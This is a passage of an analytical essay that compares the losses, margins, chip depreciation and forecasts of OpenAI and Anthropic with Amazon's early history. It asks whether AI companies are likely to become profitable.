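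OpenAI's audited figures, which Zitron published later, show that research and development cost $19.2 billion in 2025, well above the $15 billion that Sevilla and colleagues had assumed, but that the gross margin was also higher, at 43%. With these figures, the same method gives a gross profit of about $2.6 billion and a research cost of about $6.7 billion, so OpenAI recovered about two fifths of the cost instead of a third.

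At either rate, GPT-5 would have needed to earn for roughly a year to repay its development cost. In Amodei's example each model sells for a year, but GPT-5 lasted four months.

### How long a model earns

GPT-5's short life was partly due to competition. According to Sevilla and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. Anthropic's models also have short lives. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, reports that models no more than six months old bring in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue.

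Anthropic's existing customers have been spending far more each year, and many move to its newer model, so that figure does not mean that customers leave after six months. A customer who came for one model and stayed for the next is part of the return on the first, so counting each model separately understates what it earned. But Anthropic had to pay for the next model to keep that customer.

Older models lose value because equal performance soon becomes much cheaper. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* cites a 2025 Epoch AI finding that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a median factor of 50 a year, ranging from 9 to 900 depending on the task. At the median rate, a model whose price stayed the same for six months would then be competing with equally good models at a seventh of that price.

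Some of those alternatives are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the companies that host them compete mainly on the cost of computing. In October 2026 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The gap may be shorter for other kinds of work. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* calls this short lead the main weakness in Amodei's argument, since a model that needs a year to repay its cost may have only six months before customers can get something similar for much less.

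So far, customers have kept paying for the newest models. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 despite its price cuts. A company can therefore charge high prices for a long time if it keeps replacing its models with newer ones.

### Does revenue grow as fast as spending?

OpenAI's accounts allow a rough test across all its models. In 2025 it made a gross profit of $5.6 billion, which was 71% of what it had spent on research and development in 2024. To recover its 2025 research and development spending from 2026 gross profit, it would need about $45 billion in revenue in 2026 at the same gross margin. Its third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, the highest quarterly figure reported so far, so it probably won't recover that spending unless its margin has improved.

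Anthropic does not separate training from its other computing costs, but its revenue can be compared with the total. The quarterly ratios below come from figures that Sacra, which researches private companies, took from the prospectus.

| Anthropic | Revenue for each dollar spent on computing and infrastructure |
|---|---|
| January to September 2025 | about $0.58 |
| First quarter of 2026 | about $1.40 |
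| Second quarter of 2026 | $2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $1.72 |

Anthropic's recent results are the strongest evidence for Amodei's argument. In his example the yearly loss grows tenfold, but Anthropic's operating loss shrank from more than $8 billion in 2025 to $1.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, even though its spending on computing more than quadrupled. Its customers were paying for nearly all of the next model as well as the current one.

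Part of the reason is that Anthropic had bought too little computing capacity to meet demand, and the ratio fell once it rented more at short notice. Over the longer run, revenue has to grow about as fast as computing costs to keep the ratios steady. Epoch AI estimates that those costs are growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and about threefold at OpenAI.

Nobody knows whether the spending will pay off. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, points out that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has promised to spend on computing. Its revenue was running at about $68 billion a year in the third quarter. Williams thinks Anthropic could easily recoup the money if growth continues, but that demand for its products may be close to saturation.

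### Could a company stop raising its spending?

In 2001 Amazon cut its spending in every major category, including technology, and its sales still grew by 13%. No leading AI company has tried this, and the closest evidence suggests that customers notice quickly when a model falls behind.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed sharply in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz blames a period in which users disliked several of Anthropic's new models and were impressed by OpenAI's, though he also mentions claims that customers use AI less in the summer. Anthropic lost ground even though it was still spending heavily. Even so, its revenue rose 47% in those three months, which suggests that many customers will put up with a slightly worse model.

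Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own research, and that it would accept a general slowdown only if the whole industry joined in. If so, its managers do not believe they could cut spending without losing customers unless their rivals cut spending too.

A slowdown that affected every company would be different, and Amodei's profitable ending assumes one. If no company could train a larger model, none would lose customers by failing to do so. But open-weight developers would still have time to catch up, and prices would then fall. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's contracts that a lack of finance would probably not be the immediate obstacle to further growth in computing power, so it is unlikely to cause such a slowdown soon.

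Contracts also make it harder to stop spending. Anthropic could not cancel most of its computing commitments at short notice if a model performed worse than expected. It could use the capacity to serve customers instead of training, but only if it had enough customers.

### Training, inference and gross margin

Training costs roughly the same whether a model ends up with one customer or a million. The cost of inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests, grows with the number of requests. A company that loses money on inference loses more as it grows, whereas one that makes money on inference can in principle grow until it has covered the cost of training. This is why people argue about gross margin, which counts the cost of inference but not the cost of training.

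The same chips can train models and serve users, however, so a company has to decide how to divide their cost between the two. A company that serves users during the day and trains at night could charge idle hours to either activity. Companies face the same choice with engineers who work on both, and with adjustments to a model that is already on sale. Auditors would expect a reasonable and consistent method, but several methods can be reasonable.

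Reclassifying a cost from inference to training raises the gross margin without changing the operating result. It can also make an individual model look more profitable. Suppose a model brings in $200 million, costs $60 million to run and cost $100 million to train, which leaves $40 million. If the company relabels $20 million of the running cost as training for the next model, the current model appears to make $60 million. The next model costs $1 billion to train, so the extra $20 million adds only 2% to its cost.

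The cost of serving free users is the largest OpenAI expense that is hard to classify. Sevilla and colleagues cite press reports that OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on inference in 2025, about $4.5 billion of it for paying users, and they think OpenAI counts some or all of the rest as marketing. The table shows how OpenAI's gross margin for 2025 depends on how these costs are classified.

| Costs counted against OpenAI's revenue of $13.1 billion | Billions of dollars | Gross margin |
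|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue in the audited accounts | 7.5 | 43% |
| All inference, as implied by the reported 33% margin | 8.8 | 33% |
| Audited cost of revenue plus $4 billion for free users | 11.5 | 12% |

The operating loss is $20.9 billion in every row. The third row applies only if OpenAI counted all its free users' computing as marketing. This is plausible because inference for paying users and a 20% revenue share for Microsoft would total about $7.1 billion, nearly all of the audited cost of revenue, leaving little room in it for free users' computing. However, Microsoft was OpenAI's main supplier of computing but received only $0.5 billion from the marketing budget, so other suppliers would have had to run most of the free service.

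Obsolete, a newsletter, accepted the audited figure in a dispute with Zitron, who had argued that OpenAI loses money on its typical customer. It challenged a reader to produce evidence that the cost of revenue left out any inference, and added that investors who can see the books would not fund a company that lost money on each sale. That last argument is weak, because investors may accept such losses for a while if they expect costs to fall. But the 43% margin and Epoch AI's lower estimate are both positive, so the available figures suggest that OpenAI earns something on each request before its other costs.

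Prices charged elsewhere are not much help. The LessWrong post *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek's price of $0.87 per million tokens of output for its V4-Pro model (a token is a short piece of text). A commenter replied that this was a 75% discount on a normal price of $3.48. A temporary discount price may not cover the seller's costs.

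Anthropic's margin is even less certain. Its gross margin in the third quarter would have been 42% if all its spending on computing and infrastructure had gone to serving customers. Some of that money paid for training, so the true margin should be higher. The headline of Palazzolo's article, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, puts it at 85%. If that margin applies to the first half of 2026, serving customers cost about $2.4 billion, a little over a quarter of the $8.95 billion spent on computing and infrastructure. Anthropic had projected a gross margin of around 40% in December 2025, according to Sevilla and colleagues. Costs can fall fast, but such a large change in under a year suggests that the two figures may also measure different things.

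### How long do AI chips last?

The cost of training and inference depends on how quickly the chips wear out or become obsolete. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip but only $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Servers make up 60% of its total cost over time. The yearly cost therefore depends mostly on how many years the owner spreads the purchase price over.

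Suppose a company buys $10 billion of chips that bring in $3 billion a year after running costs.

| Assumed life | Yearly depreciation, billions of dollars | Yearly profit, billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3.3 | −0.3 |
| 5 years | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 years | 1.7 | 1.3 |

If the company assumes the chips will last six years but has to scrap them after three, it reports a total profit of $4 billion and then writes off the remaining $5 billion of their cost.

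In November 2025, Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, accused the large cloud companies of inflating their profits in this way. He argued that manufacturers release new chips too often for old ones to stay useful for five or six years. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, replied that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because the chips stay in use that long.

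A chip that still works may no longer be worth the electricity it uses. When power is scarce, it makes sense for an owner to replace an old chip as soon as a new one would earn enough extra from the same supply. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips are evidently much better at this work than their raw power suggests. This supports Burry's side, as does Amazon's decision in 2025 to shorten the estimated useful life of some of its servers.

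The shortage of computing capacity in 2026 supports Nvidia's side. Anthropic paid far more than usual for capacity at short notice, and in such a market there are customers even for old chips. That argument holds only while the shortage lasts, so anyone who assumes a five-year life for chips bought in 2026 is partly forecasting demand for AI in 2031.

When an AI company rents its computers, the owner chooses how to depreciate them, but the contract determines who bears the loss if they lose their value early. Cape Fear Advisors describes several of Anthropic's contracts, which divide this risk very differently.

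| Arrangement | Who loses if the equipment is no longer worth its rent |
|---|---|
| SpaceX computing, which either side can end with 90 days' notice | SpaceX, once the notice period is over |
| Google chips that a leasing company bought with about $35 billion of debt | Anthropic while it keeps paying; if it cannot, Broadcom for up to $29 billion and then the lenders |
| A 20-year lease on a site in Kentucky owned by the data-centre company TeraWulf | Anthropic, which still owes the rent |

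If each set of chips lasts five years, the Kentucky site will need three replacement sets before its lease ends.

Short contracts cost more partly because the chips' owner may have to find a new customer within months. The short contracts for Anthropic's third-quarter capacity were expensive, but they gave it some protection against being left with old chips. Once it moves to long-term contracts, as it plans to, it will carry more of that risk.

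### How models compare with warehouses and software

The warehouses, software and data centres that Amazon paid for from 2004 to 2014 differ from trained models in how long they last, how much they are worth to others and how easily rivals can copy them.

| | Useful life | Value to another company | Who can copy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | Decades | Another business can rent it | Anyone with the money, but it pays only with enough orders |
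| Amazon's own software | Two years in Amazon's accounts, with constant rewriting | Little | Rivals can imitate what it does without seeing the code |
| AI chips | Five to six years in Amazon's accounts, but disputed | High while computing is scarce | Anyone who can buy them |
| Trained model | Months as a leading product | High at first, but it falls quickly | Rivals have matched leading models within months |

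Amazon's warehouses remained useful when a competitor built one nearby. Running a delivery network cheaply also required a large volume of orders, so a new competitor would have lost money for years before matching Amazon's cost per parcel. An AI company's customers, however, can switch immediately if a competitor releases a better model, and usage-based contracts make that easy.

AI companies have the advantage of scale that Bezos described for Amazon, because they can spread the cost of training a model over all their customers. But they have to pay a much larger fixed cost again for the next model, often within a year.

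Amazon's software is the closer comparison. Its engineers rewrote the code constantly, and Amazon expensed most of their pay, just as AI companies expense training. Much of the value lay in what those engineers learned and in the services they built on earlier work, including AWS. AI companies may be benefiting in a similar way. Sevilla and colleagues note that research for GPT-5 probably helps OpenAI build its successors, as do the company's data, tools and staff experience.

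That knowledge is harder to keep private than Amazon's was, because researchers change employers and publish some of their methods, and developers of open-weight models release the models themselves. Open-weight models trail by six to seven months in cybersecurity, which is a rough measure of how long a lead lasts in that field. One company could keep most of the benefit of its research only if that gap were longer or models repaid their costs faster than GPT-5 did.

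A failed AI model also leaves its developer with less to recover than Amazon had when it closed buildings in 2001. Amazon could sublet some of them, although it still lost money on the leases. Nobody will take over a disappointing model, but its developer can use the chips for other work if it still has enough customers to keep them busy.

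## How do the AI companies' losses compare in size with Amazon's?

OpenAI's losses are much larger than Amazon's ever were, both in dollars and relative to revenue. Its operating loss was 160% of revenue in 2025, while Amazon's peaked at 37% of sales in 1999. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was about 39 times Amazon's worst annual net loss, adjusted for inflation, but its operating loss was about the same, at a yearly rate, as Amazon's in 2000. US consumer prices are now roughly 1.9 times what they were in 2000, so amounts "in 2026 prices" below are Amazon's original figures multiplied by 1.9.

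### Deutsche Bank's $143 billion

In late 2025, Deutsche Bank analysts expected OpenAI's free cash flow to total about minus $143 billion between 2024 and 2029. They wrote that no startup had "operated with losses on anything approaching this scale", according to *OpenAI’s forecast $143 billion loss raises stakes for AI monetization* by EMARKETER, a market research company. EMARKETER compared the forecast with the early losses of Amazon, Uber and Tesla. Buntz made a similar list in *The Burn Rate Hall of Fame*, with a lower projection for OpenAI, and noted that the list mixed different measures.

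| Billions of dollars | EMARKETER | Buntz |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 1, over almost five years | 3 (net losses through 2002) |
| Uber | about 18, over six years | 31.7 (net losses through 2023) |
| Tesla | 9, over nine years | 10 (estimated free cash outflow through 2019) |
| OpenAI | 143 (forecast free cash outflow, 2024–29) | 115 (forecast cash burn through 2029) |

OpenAI will lose 143 times as much as Amazon did according to EMARKETER's figures, and about 38 times as much according to Buntz's. Most of the difference comes from their figures for Amazon's losses. EMARKETER's $1 billion is close to Amazon's free cash outflow, which was $813 million from 1999 to 2001. According to Amazon's annual reports, its operations used $341 million in that period and it spent $472 million on equipment and software. Buntz's $3 billion is Amazon's net losses, which include write-downs of companies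 that Amazon had bought with its own shares.

Free cash flow gives the fairer comparison because Deutsche Bank used it for OpenAI. Amazon's outflow was about $1.5 billion in 2026 prices, and Deutsche Bank's forecast of OpenAI's outflow is a little over 90 times as large.

The periods also differ. EMARKETER's "almost five years" fits the time between Amazon's stock market listing in May 1997 and early 2002, when Amazon had been in business for almost eight years. The six years in the OpenAI forecast begin in 2024, nine years after the company's founding.

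A bigger weakness of the comparison is that Amazon's losses had already happened, while most of OpenAI's were still a forecast. Companies can change their spending in response to a bad forecast, as Amazon did in 2001, when it ended the year with eight times the cash that its critics at Lehman Brothers had expected. Forecasts can also be too optimistic, and OpenAI's loss for 2025 was more than twice what it had planned. Companies with large losses don't always become profitable, either. Buntz's list includes WeWork, an office-rental company that had lost $20.7 billion when it went bankrupt in November 2023.

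### The same measures for all three companies

The table below shows operating results and operating cash flow as percentages of revenue, so the figures need no adjustment for inflation. Amazon's figures come from its annual reports.

| | Operating result, % of revenue | Operating cash flow, % of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 1999 | −37 | −6 |
| Amazon, 2000 | −31 | −5 |
| Amazon, 2001 | −13 | −4 |
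| Amazon, 2002 | 2 | 4 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | −160 | not published |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | about −135 | not published |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about −175 | about −130 (first half) |
| Anthropic, January–September 2026 | −4 | 24 (first half) |

OpenAI's figure for the third quarter of 2026 is an estimate. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, or 109% of revenue. That excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Wall Street Journal's coverage. Including it brings the loss to $13.5 billion. If OpenAI also excluded other costs, the GAAP loss would be larger still.

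Anthropic's 2025 figure is also an estimate, based on an operating loss of just over $8 billion and revenue of $4.6 billion. By this estimate, only a year ago Anthropic was losing at least as much per dollar of revenue as OpenAI.

The next table compares how much cash each company raised from outside and how long it took to bring in more cash than it used.

| | Cash raised, billions of dollars | Cash flow positive since | Years after founding |
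|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 2.4 by the end of 2001 (4.5 in 2026 prices) | 2002 | 8 |
| OpenAI | more than 40 by the end of 2025 | 2029 or 2030, according to its 2025 plan | 14 or 15 |
| Anthropic | about 220 by November 2026 | first half of 2026 | 5 |

Amazon's total consists of its bonds, convertible notes and share sales, and excludes the shares it issued to buy other companies. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June. In November 2026 it sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each in its stock market listing, raising $79.4 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026).

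The $40 billion figure for OpenAI is a minimum because it counts only one commitment, from the Japanese investor SoftBank. SoftBank delivered the last of that money in December 2025, according to Sahi's *The Burning Billions*. Buntz lists another $100 billion that OpenAI was seeking.

Counting the years from founding makes OpenAI look bad, because it began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory (Deutsche Bank Research, 2026). It had no product to sell for its first few years, whereas Amazon opened its shop within about a year of its founding.

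### What changes with the measure

| In 2026 prices | Amazon, 2000 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net loss, billions of dollars | 2.7 | 60.4 | 104 |
| Operating loss, billions of dollars | 1.6 | 20.9 | 1.3 |
| Operating loss, % of revenue | 31 | 160 | 4 |

Anthropic has the largest loss in the first row and the smallest in the other two. Nearly all of its net loss was the non-cash charge on its convertible notes. Non-operating items made up a much smaller share of Amazon's net loss in 2000.

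OpenAI's loss is far larger than Amazon's in every row. Amazon's operating losses from its founding through 2001 totaled about $2.0 billion, or $3.9 billion in 2026 prices. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI loses that much in less than four weeks.

Dividing losses by revenue adjusts for OpenAI being a bigger company than Amazon was, but it makes Amazon look better than it should. A retailer's sales include the full price of the goods it resells, most of which goes to its suppliers. Gross profit is a better measure of what a company has available to cover its other costs. Amazon's operating loss in 2000 was 132% of its gross profit, and OpenAI's in 2025 was 376%. OpenAI's loss was therefore a little under three times as large as Amazon's relative to gross profit, compared with five times relative to revenue.

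Anthropic's gross counting of marketplace sales matters less, although it inflates the company's revenue relative to competitors, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). Even if net counting cut third-quarter revenue by 19%, the operating loss would rise only from 3% to 4% of revenue.

Anthropic's operating loss has also shrunk faster relative to revenue than Amazon's did. Amazon's fell from 37% of sales to 13% in two years, partly because it cut costs. Anthropic's fell from about 175% of revenue to 4% in less than one year, while its costs were still rising. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times that of a year earlier, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). One good year is a short record, though, and Anthropic made an operating profit in only one of the past seven quarters,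 the second quarter of 2026.

OpenAI's adjusted operating loss fell from 150% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to 109% in the third, but in dollars it rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Revenue grew by about $3.3 billion between the two quarters and adjusted costs by about $4.1 billion, or roughly $1.25 for each extra dollar of revenue. The dollar loss will keep growing as long as costs rise by more than revenue.

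### Cash flow before and after buying equipment

Anthropic has bought very little equipment so far. In the first half of 2026, its capital expenditure was $482 million, or 3% of revenue, so its free cash flow was still positive, at about $3.45 billion (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Amazon spent 5% of its sales on equipment and software in 2000.

Tully expects this to change because Anthropic plans to buy some of its own chips and install them in data centres that other companies run. Anthropic's free cash flow could therefore turn negative, as Amazon's did in 2026, even if customers keep paying for Anthropic's running costs.

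Anthropic has also signed contracts that commit it to $895.4 billion of payments, of which $447.5 billion falls due before the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion by the end of September 2027, MarketWatch reports. That first year's payments are slightly more than a year's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the payments average about $116 billion a year. Anthropic can make them only if its revenue keeps growing or it raises more money, and MarketWatch quotes the company's warning that growth may not continue at all.

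Some analysts had feared higher costs. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook, which tracks private companies, had estimated that Anthropic's value could fall from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion if it spent more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and its revenue did not keep up.

### What OpenAI expected to lose

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI gave investors a plan that the Wall Street Journal later obtained. Smith (2025), in *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*, describes its main forecasts:

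- an operating loss of about $74 billion in 2028, roughly three quarters of that year's revenue
- positive cash flow from 2029 or 2030
- about $200 billion of revenue and a meaningful profit in 2030

OpenAI planned to spend about $22 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, for a loss of $9 billion. Its revenue was almost exactly as planned, at $13.07 billion, but its costs were $34 billion and its operating loss was $20.9 billion. The plan may have left out share pay, which would explain part of the gap. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI was losing money at a rate of $54 billion a year, including share pay, which is nearly three quarters of the loss it had planned for 2028.

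Smith also reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company could break even if it wanted to. The 2025 accounts suggest this would take drastic cuts. Even with no spending on research and development, OpenAI would have made an operating loss of about $1.7 billion that year, so it would also have had to reduce its marketing or the computing it provides to users.

HSBC, a British bank, was more pessimistic in November 2025. Its analysts expected OpenAI to make no profit by 2030 and to face a funding gap of $207 billion, which it would have to fill by borrowing, selling shares or earning more (Lichtenberg, 2025, *OpenAI won't make money by 2030*). They expected this even though they forecast revenue of more than $213 billion in 2030, slightly above OpenAI's own figure.

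The disagreement was therefore about costs. OpenAI drew up its plan before signing its latest computing contracts, which included a $250 billion agreement with Microsoft and a $38 billion one with Amazon. HSBC included those contracts and estimated that cloud computing and AI infrastructure would cost $792 billion between late 2025 and 2030.

HSBC's gap also depends on how many users pay. Its analysts assumed that 44% of the world's adults would use OpenAI's products by 2030, up from 10% in 2025. If 20% of users subscribed instead of 10%, OpenAI would earn another $194 billion, almost enough to fill the gap. But paying users tend to use AI more, and any extra cost of serving them would offset some of that revenue. HSBC thought OpenAI would need new capital after 2030 even on favourable assumptions.

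### How the forecasts look at the end of 2026

OpenAI has since raised its revenue forecast to more than $280 billion a year by 2030, according to Sahi. In October 2026 its annualised revenue (one recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, or a similar estimate) was about $50 billion. To reach $280 billion in four years, its revenue would have to grow by about 54% a year. That is much slower than in 2025, when revenue rose 3.5-fold, but the company would have to sustain that rate from a far larger base.

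There is reason for caution about OpenAI's revenue estimates. Its October estimate was $20 billion lower than the one it had given investors a month earlier (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Actual sales did rebound, which The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes to demand for newer models and business products.

Deutsche Bank's forecast of $143 billion still looks plausible. OpenAI's operating losses for 2024 and 2025, plus its adjusted losses for the second and third quarters of 2026, total about $51 billion. That is more than a third of the forecast, even without the first quarter of 2026. This is only a rough check, because operating losses differ from cash outflows.

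Anthropic has done much better than it forecast. In 2025 it expected to use up cash equal to about a third of its revenue in 2026 and 9% in 2027, and to break even in 2028, according to Smith. Instead, its free cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026, at 21% of revenue. The other company also made its forecasts in 2025, and within about twelve months it had lost more than twice what it planned.

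## Does Amazon's history make it likely that AI companies will become profitable?

Amazon's history shows that a company can lose billions of dollars and still become very profitable, but not that OpenAI or Anthropic probably will. Other companies with similar plans and losses went bankrupt, and AI companies have different costs and rivals from Amazon's in 2001. Anthropic's accounts are a better reason to expect profits than Amazon's history is, while OpenAI's accounts give much weaker grounds.

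### The argument step by step

People usually make the argument in a single sentence, but it has four parts:

1. Amazon lost money for years and then became very profitable.
2. Amazon lost money because it was investing in its future.
3. AI companies are losing money because they are investing in the same way.
4. AI companies will therefore become profitable too.

Amazon lost money and then prospered, but investment explains only part of its early losses. Less than a quarter of the 2000 loss came from selling and delivering goods, and much of the rest came from overpaying for other companies. The early losses did not fund Amazon Web Services, which began in 2006 and now earns most of the company's profit. Whether AI companies' losses are a similar investment depends largely on whether their models earn back what they cost, and GPT-5 had not done so after four months.

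Even if AI companies are investing as Amazon did, they could still fail. Webvan, an online grocer, ordered $1 billion of automated warehouses in 1999 and went bankrupt two years later.

Amazon's history is enough to show that losses do not rule out later profits. To conclude that losses like these make later profits likely, someone would also have to know how often companies with such losses succeed, or have a reason to think that AI companies share what made Amazon succeed.

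Packy McCormick writes in Not Boring that AI developers are "not definitely bad businesses because they're losing money". He says that Amazon and Uber accepted "short-term pain for long-term strategic solitude", but that AI developers will not get the same reward if their models all keep improving at about the same rate.

The more careful optimists base their case on how a business works, not on precedent. In his 2013 defence of Amazon, Wei wrote that its core business "does generate a profit with most every transaction at its current price level". He expected Amazon to report a profit once its sales outgrew its fixed costs, and sooner if it built fewer warehouses. Amodei similarly argues that each AI model can earn more than it cost. Outsiders can check claims like these against a company's accounts.

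### The companies that did not survive

People remember Amazon because it survived. Judging loss-making companies by the famous survivors is called survivorship bias, and it makes success look more common than it is. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida who collects data on US stock market listings, has pointed out that for every Apple and Amazon there were hundreds of hyped technology companies that people have since forgotten (Colliander, 2026, *Tre AI-bolag slår 45 år av börsnoteringar*).

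| Company | Business | Losses | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets.com | Online pet supplies | Most of about $300 million raised from investors | Closed in November 2000 |
| eToys | Online toy shop | $190 million in the year to March 2000, on sales of $151 million | Bankrupt in March 2001 |
| Webvan | Online groceries | $453 million in 2000, on sales of $178 million | Bankrupt in July 2001 |
| WeWork | Office rental | $20.7 billion in total | Bankrupt in November 2023, now smaller |
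| Uber | Ride-hailing | $31.7 billion in total | First yearly operating profit in 2023 |
| Amazon | Online retail | $3.0 billion by the end of 2002 | First yearly profit in 2003 |

In 2000 Amazon's net loss was 51 cents per dollar of sales, compared with $1.26 at eToys and $2.54 at Webvan, two online shops that failed. OpenAI's operating loss in 2025 was $1.60 per dollar of revenue, closer to the failed shops' losses than to Amazon's. But this ratio is a poor predictor of profitability. Anthropic was losing about $1.75 per dollar of revenue in 2025 and came close to breaking even within a year.

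McCormick worked for a competitor of WeWork and often bid for the same buildings. His company found no assumption about rents that would let WeWork make money at the prices it paid. Opening more offices on those terms could only add to WeWork's losses, although its supporters compared it with Amazon.

Uber is the best modern precedent for the optimists. Its operations had started to generate cash by 2022, when they brought in more than $600 million. McCormick writes that Uber "burned $9.1 billion in 2022", but that was its net loss, and about $7 billion of it came from a fall in the value of its stakes in other companies.

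Luck played a part in which internet companies survived. After technology shares peaked in March 2000, investors largely stopped funding internet companies that lost money, and Pets.com, eToys and Webvan all closed within 16 months of the peak. Amazon had sold its euro notes the month before the peak, and without that money it would have been close to running out of cash a year later.

OpenAI and Anthropic have more time to become profitable than the dot-com companies had. According to McCormick, OpenAI announced a $122 billion fundraising in early 2026. If it all arrives in cash, it would cover a little over two years of operating losses at the third-quarter rate. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, it sold $26 billion of shares privately to a group that included Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia, on top of its public sale (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody’s bragging about*).

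### How loss-making companies have done on average

Losing money at the time of a stock market listing used to be unusual. Ritter (2026) found in *Initial Public Offerings* that 19% of the companies that listed in the 1980s had lost money over the previous year. The share was 36% in 1997, when Amazon listed, 78% in 1999 and 2000, and 70% between 2011 and 2025.

Ritter (2025), in *Initial Public Offerings*, also measured shareholders' returns over the three years after the first day's close. The table covers 9,181 companies that listed between 1980 and 2023 and states sales in 2024 prices.

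| Company at listing | Number | Average three-year return | Difference from the market, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-making, sales under $100 million | 2,863 | −10.2% | −40.5 |
| Profitable, sales under $100 million | 2,305 | 25.7% | −25.3 |
| Loss-making, sales over $100 million | 1,011 | 26.6% | −2.3 |
| Profitable, sales over $100 million | 3,002 | 40.3% | −3.0 |

Amazon's sales were well under $100 million when it listed, which put it in the group with the worst average returns. Among companies with sales above $100 million, the unprofitable ones did about as well against the market as the profitable ones. Large unprofitable technology companies beat the market by 11 percentage points on average.

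That last figure favours the AI companies, but it excludes the 856 companies that listed in 1999 and 2000, whose shares lost 53% on average over three years. An investor in 2026 would need to know whether the present market is more like an ordinary year or more like 1999, and the averages do not show which.

Results also varied widely around the averages. Of the 3,876 larger companies that listed between 1975 and 2020, 48% had lost money for first-day buyers after five years. Only five multiplied those buyers' money more than twentyfold.

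These figures measure share returns, and a company can become profitable while its shares do badly. The closest evidence on profits is in *Where Have All the IPOs Gone*, by Gao, Ritter and Zhu, which looked at small companies that had listed within the previous three years. Fewer than 60% of them were making losses in any year from 1980 to 1997, and more than 60% were in every later year studied. But the study doesn't follow companies beyond those three years, and Amazon took six years from its listing to make its first yearly profit. To calculate how likely a loss-making company is to become profitable, someone would have to follow each one until it made a profit, failed or was sold.

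Even a complete count would consist mostly of companies much smaller than Anthropic. The median technology company that listed in 2025 had yearly revenue of about $93 million, while Anthropic's revenue in the twelve months before its listing was about $35 billion.

### Does growth bring in cash or use it up?

Amazon sold goods before it had to pay for them, so growing sales brought in cash. AI companies have to reserve computing capacity long before customers pay to use it, which makes growth riskier.

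The table compares two invented companies that each expect sales of $200 million and a profit of $10 million. The retailer can order fewer goods if sales disappoint, while the AI developer has already promised to pay for its computing.

| Millions of dollars | Retailer, as planned | Retailer, sales 25% lower | AI developer, as planned | AI developer, sales 25% lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 200 | 150 | 200 | 150 |
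| Goods or computing | −150 | −112.5 | −150 | −150 |
| Other costs | −40 | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| **Result** | **10** | **−2.5** | **10** | **−40** |

The AI developer could reduce its loss by renting out spare capacity or using it for training. Renting it out would work well during a shortage, but a fall in demand for AI would probably end the shortage.

The best reply to this objection is that Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026 while the company was growing quickly.

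More than half of that $3.9 billion was pay that Anthropic's staff received in shares. Paying in shares saves cash only while staff want them. If the share price fell a long way, Anthropic would have to hand out many more shares or pay higher salaries.

Anthropic's commitments are the larger risk. Tully counted seven computing contracts worth $630 billion in the company's prospectus and found that Anthropic cannot cancel about $441 billion of that, or 70%. Its cash flow in early 2026 does not reflect most of those payments because they were not yet due.

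OpenAI has not published its operating cash flow, but its operating losses suggest that its growth is still using cash. Amazon's operations also used cash from 1999 to 2001, so this does not rule out a similar recovery for OpenAI.

### Does it cost less to serve each customer?

McCormick describes Amazon as a business with high fixed costs, where each extra customer was cheaper to serve, and contrasts it with AI companies, which pay for computing for every request. But Amazon also paid for every book and parcel. In 2000, its goods and shipping cost 76 cents of each dollar of sales. Serving customers cost OpenAI 57 cents of each dollar of revenue in 2025, so OpenAI kept more of each dollar than Amazon did.

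Amazon's finances improved because its running costs grew more slowly than its sales, so they fell from 35% of sales in 2000 to 27% in 2001. OpenAI's costs, excluding the cost of serving customers, also fell from 266% of revenue in 2024 to 203% in 2025, but that share would have to fall much further for the company to make a profit.

Optimists expect the cost of inference to keep falling. Whether that helps profits depends on what happens to prices. If a company charges $1 for a task that costs it 57 cents, it earns 43 cents before other expenses, and a lower cost raises that amount only if the price falls by less than the cost does.

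| | Price | Cost | Kept by the company | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $1.00 | $0.57 | $0.43 | 43% |
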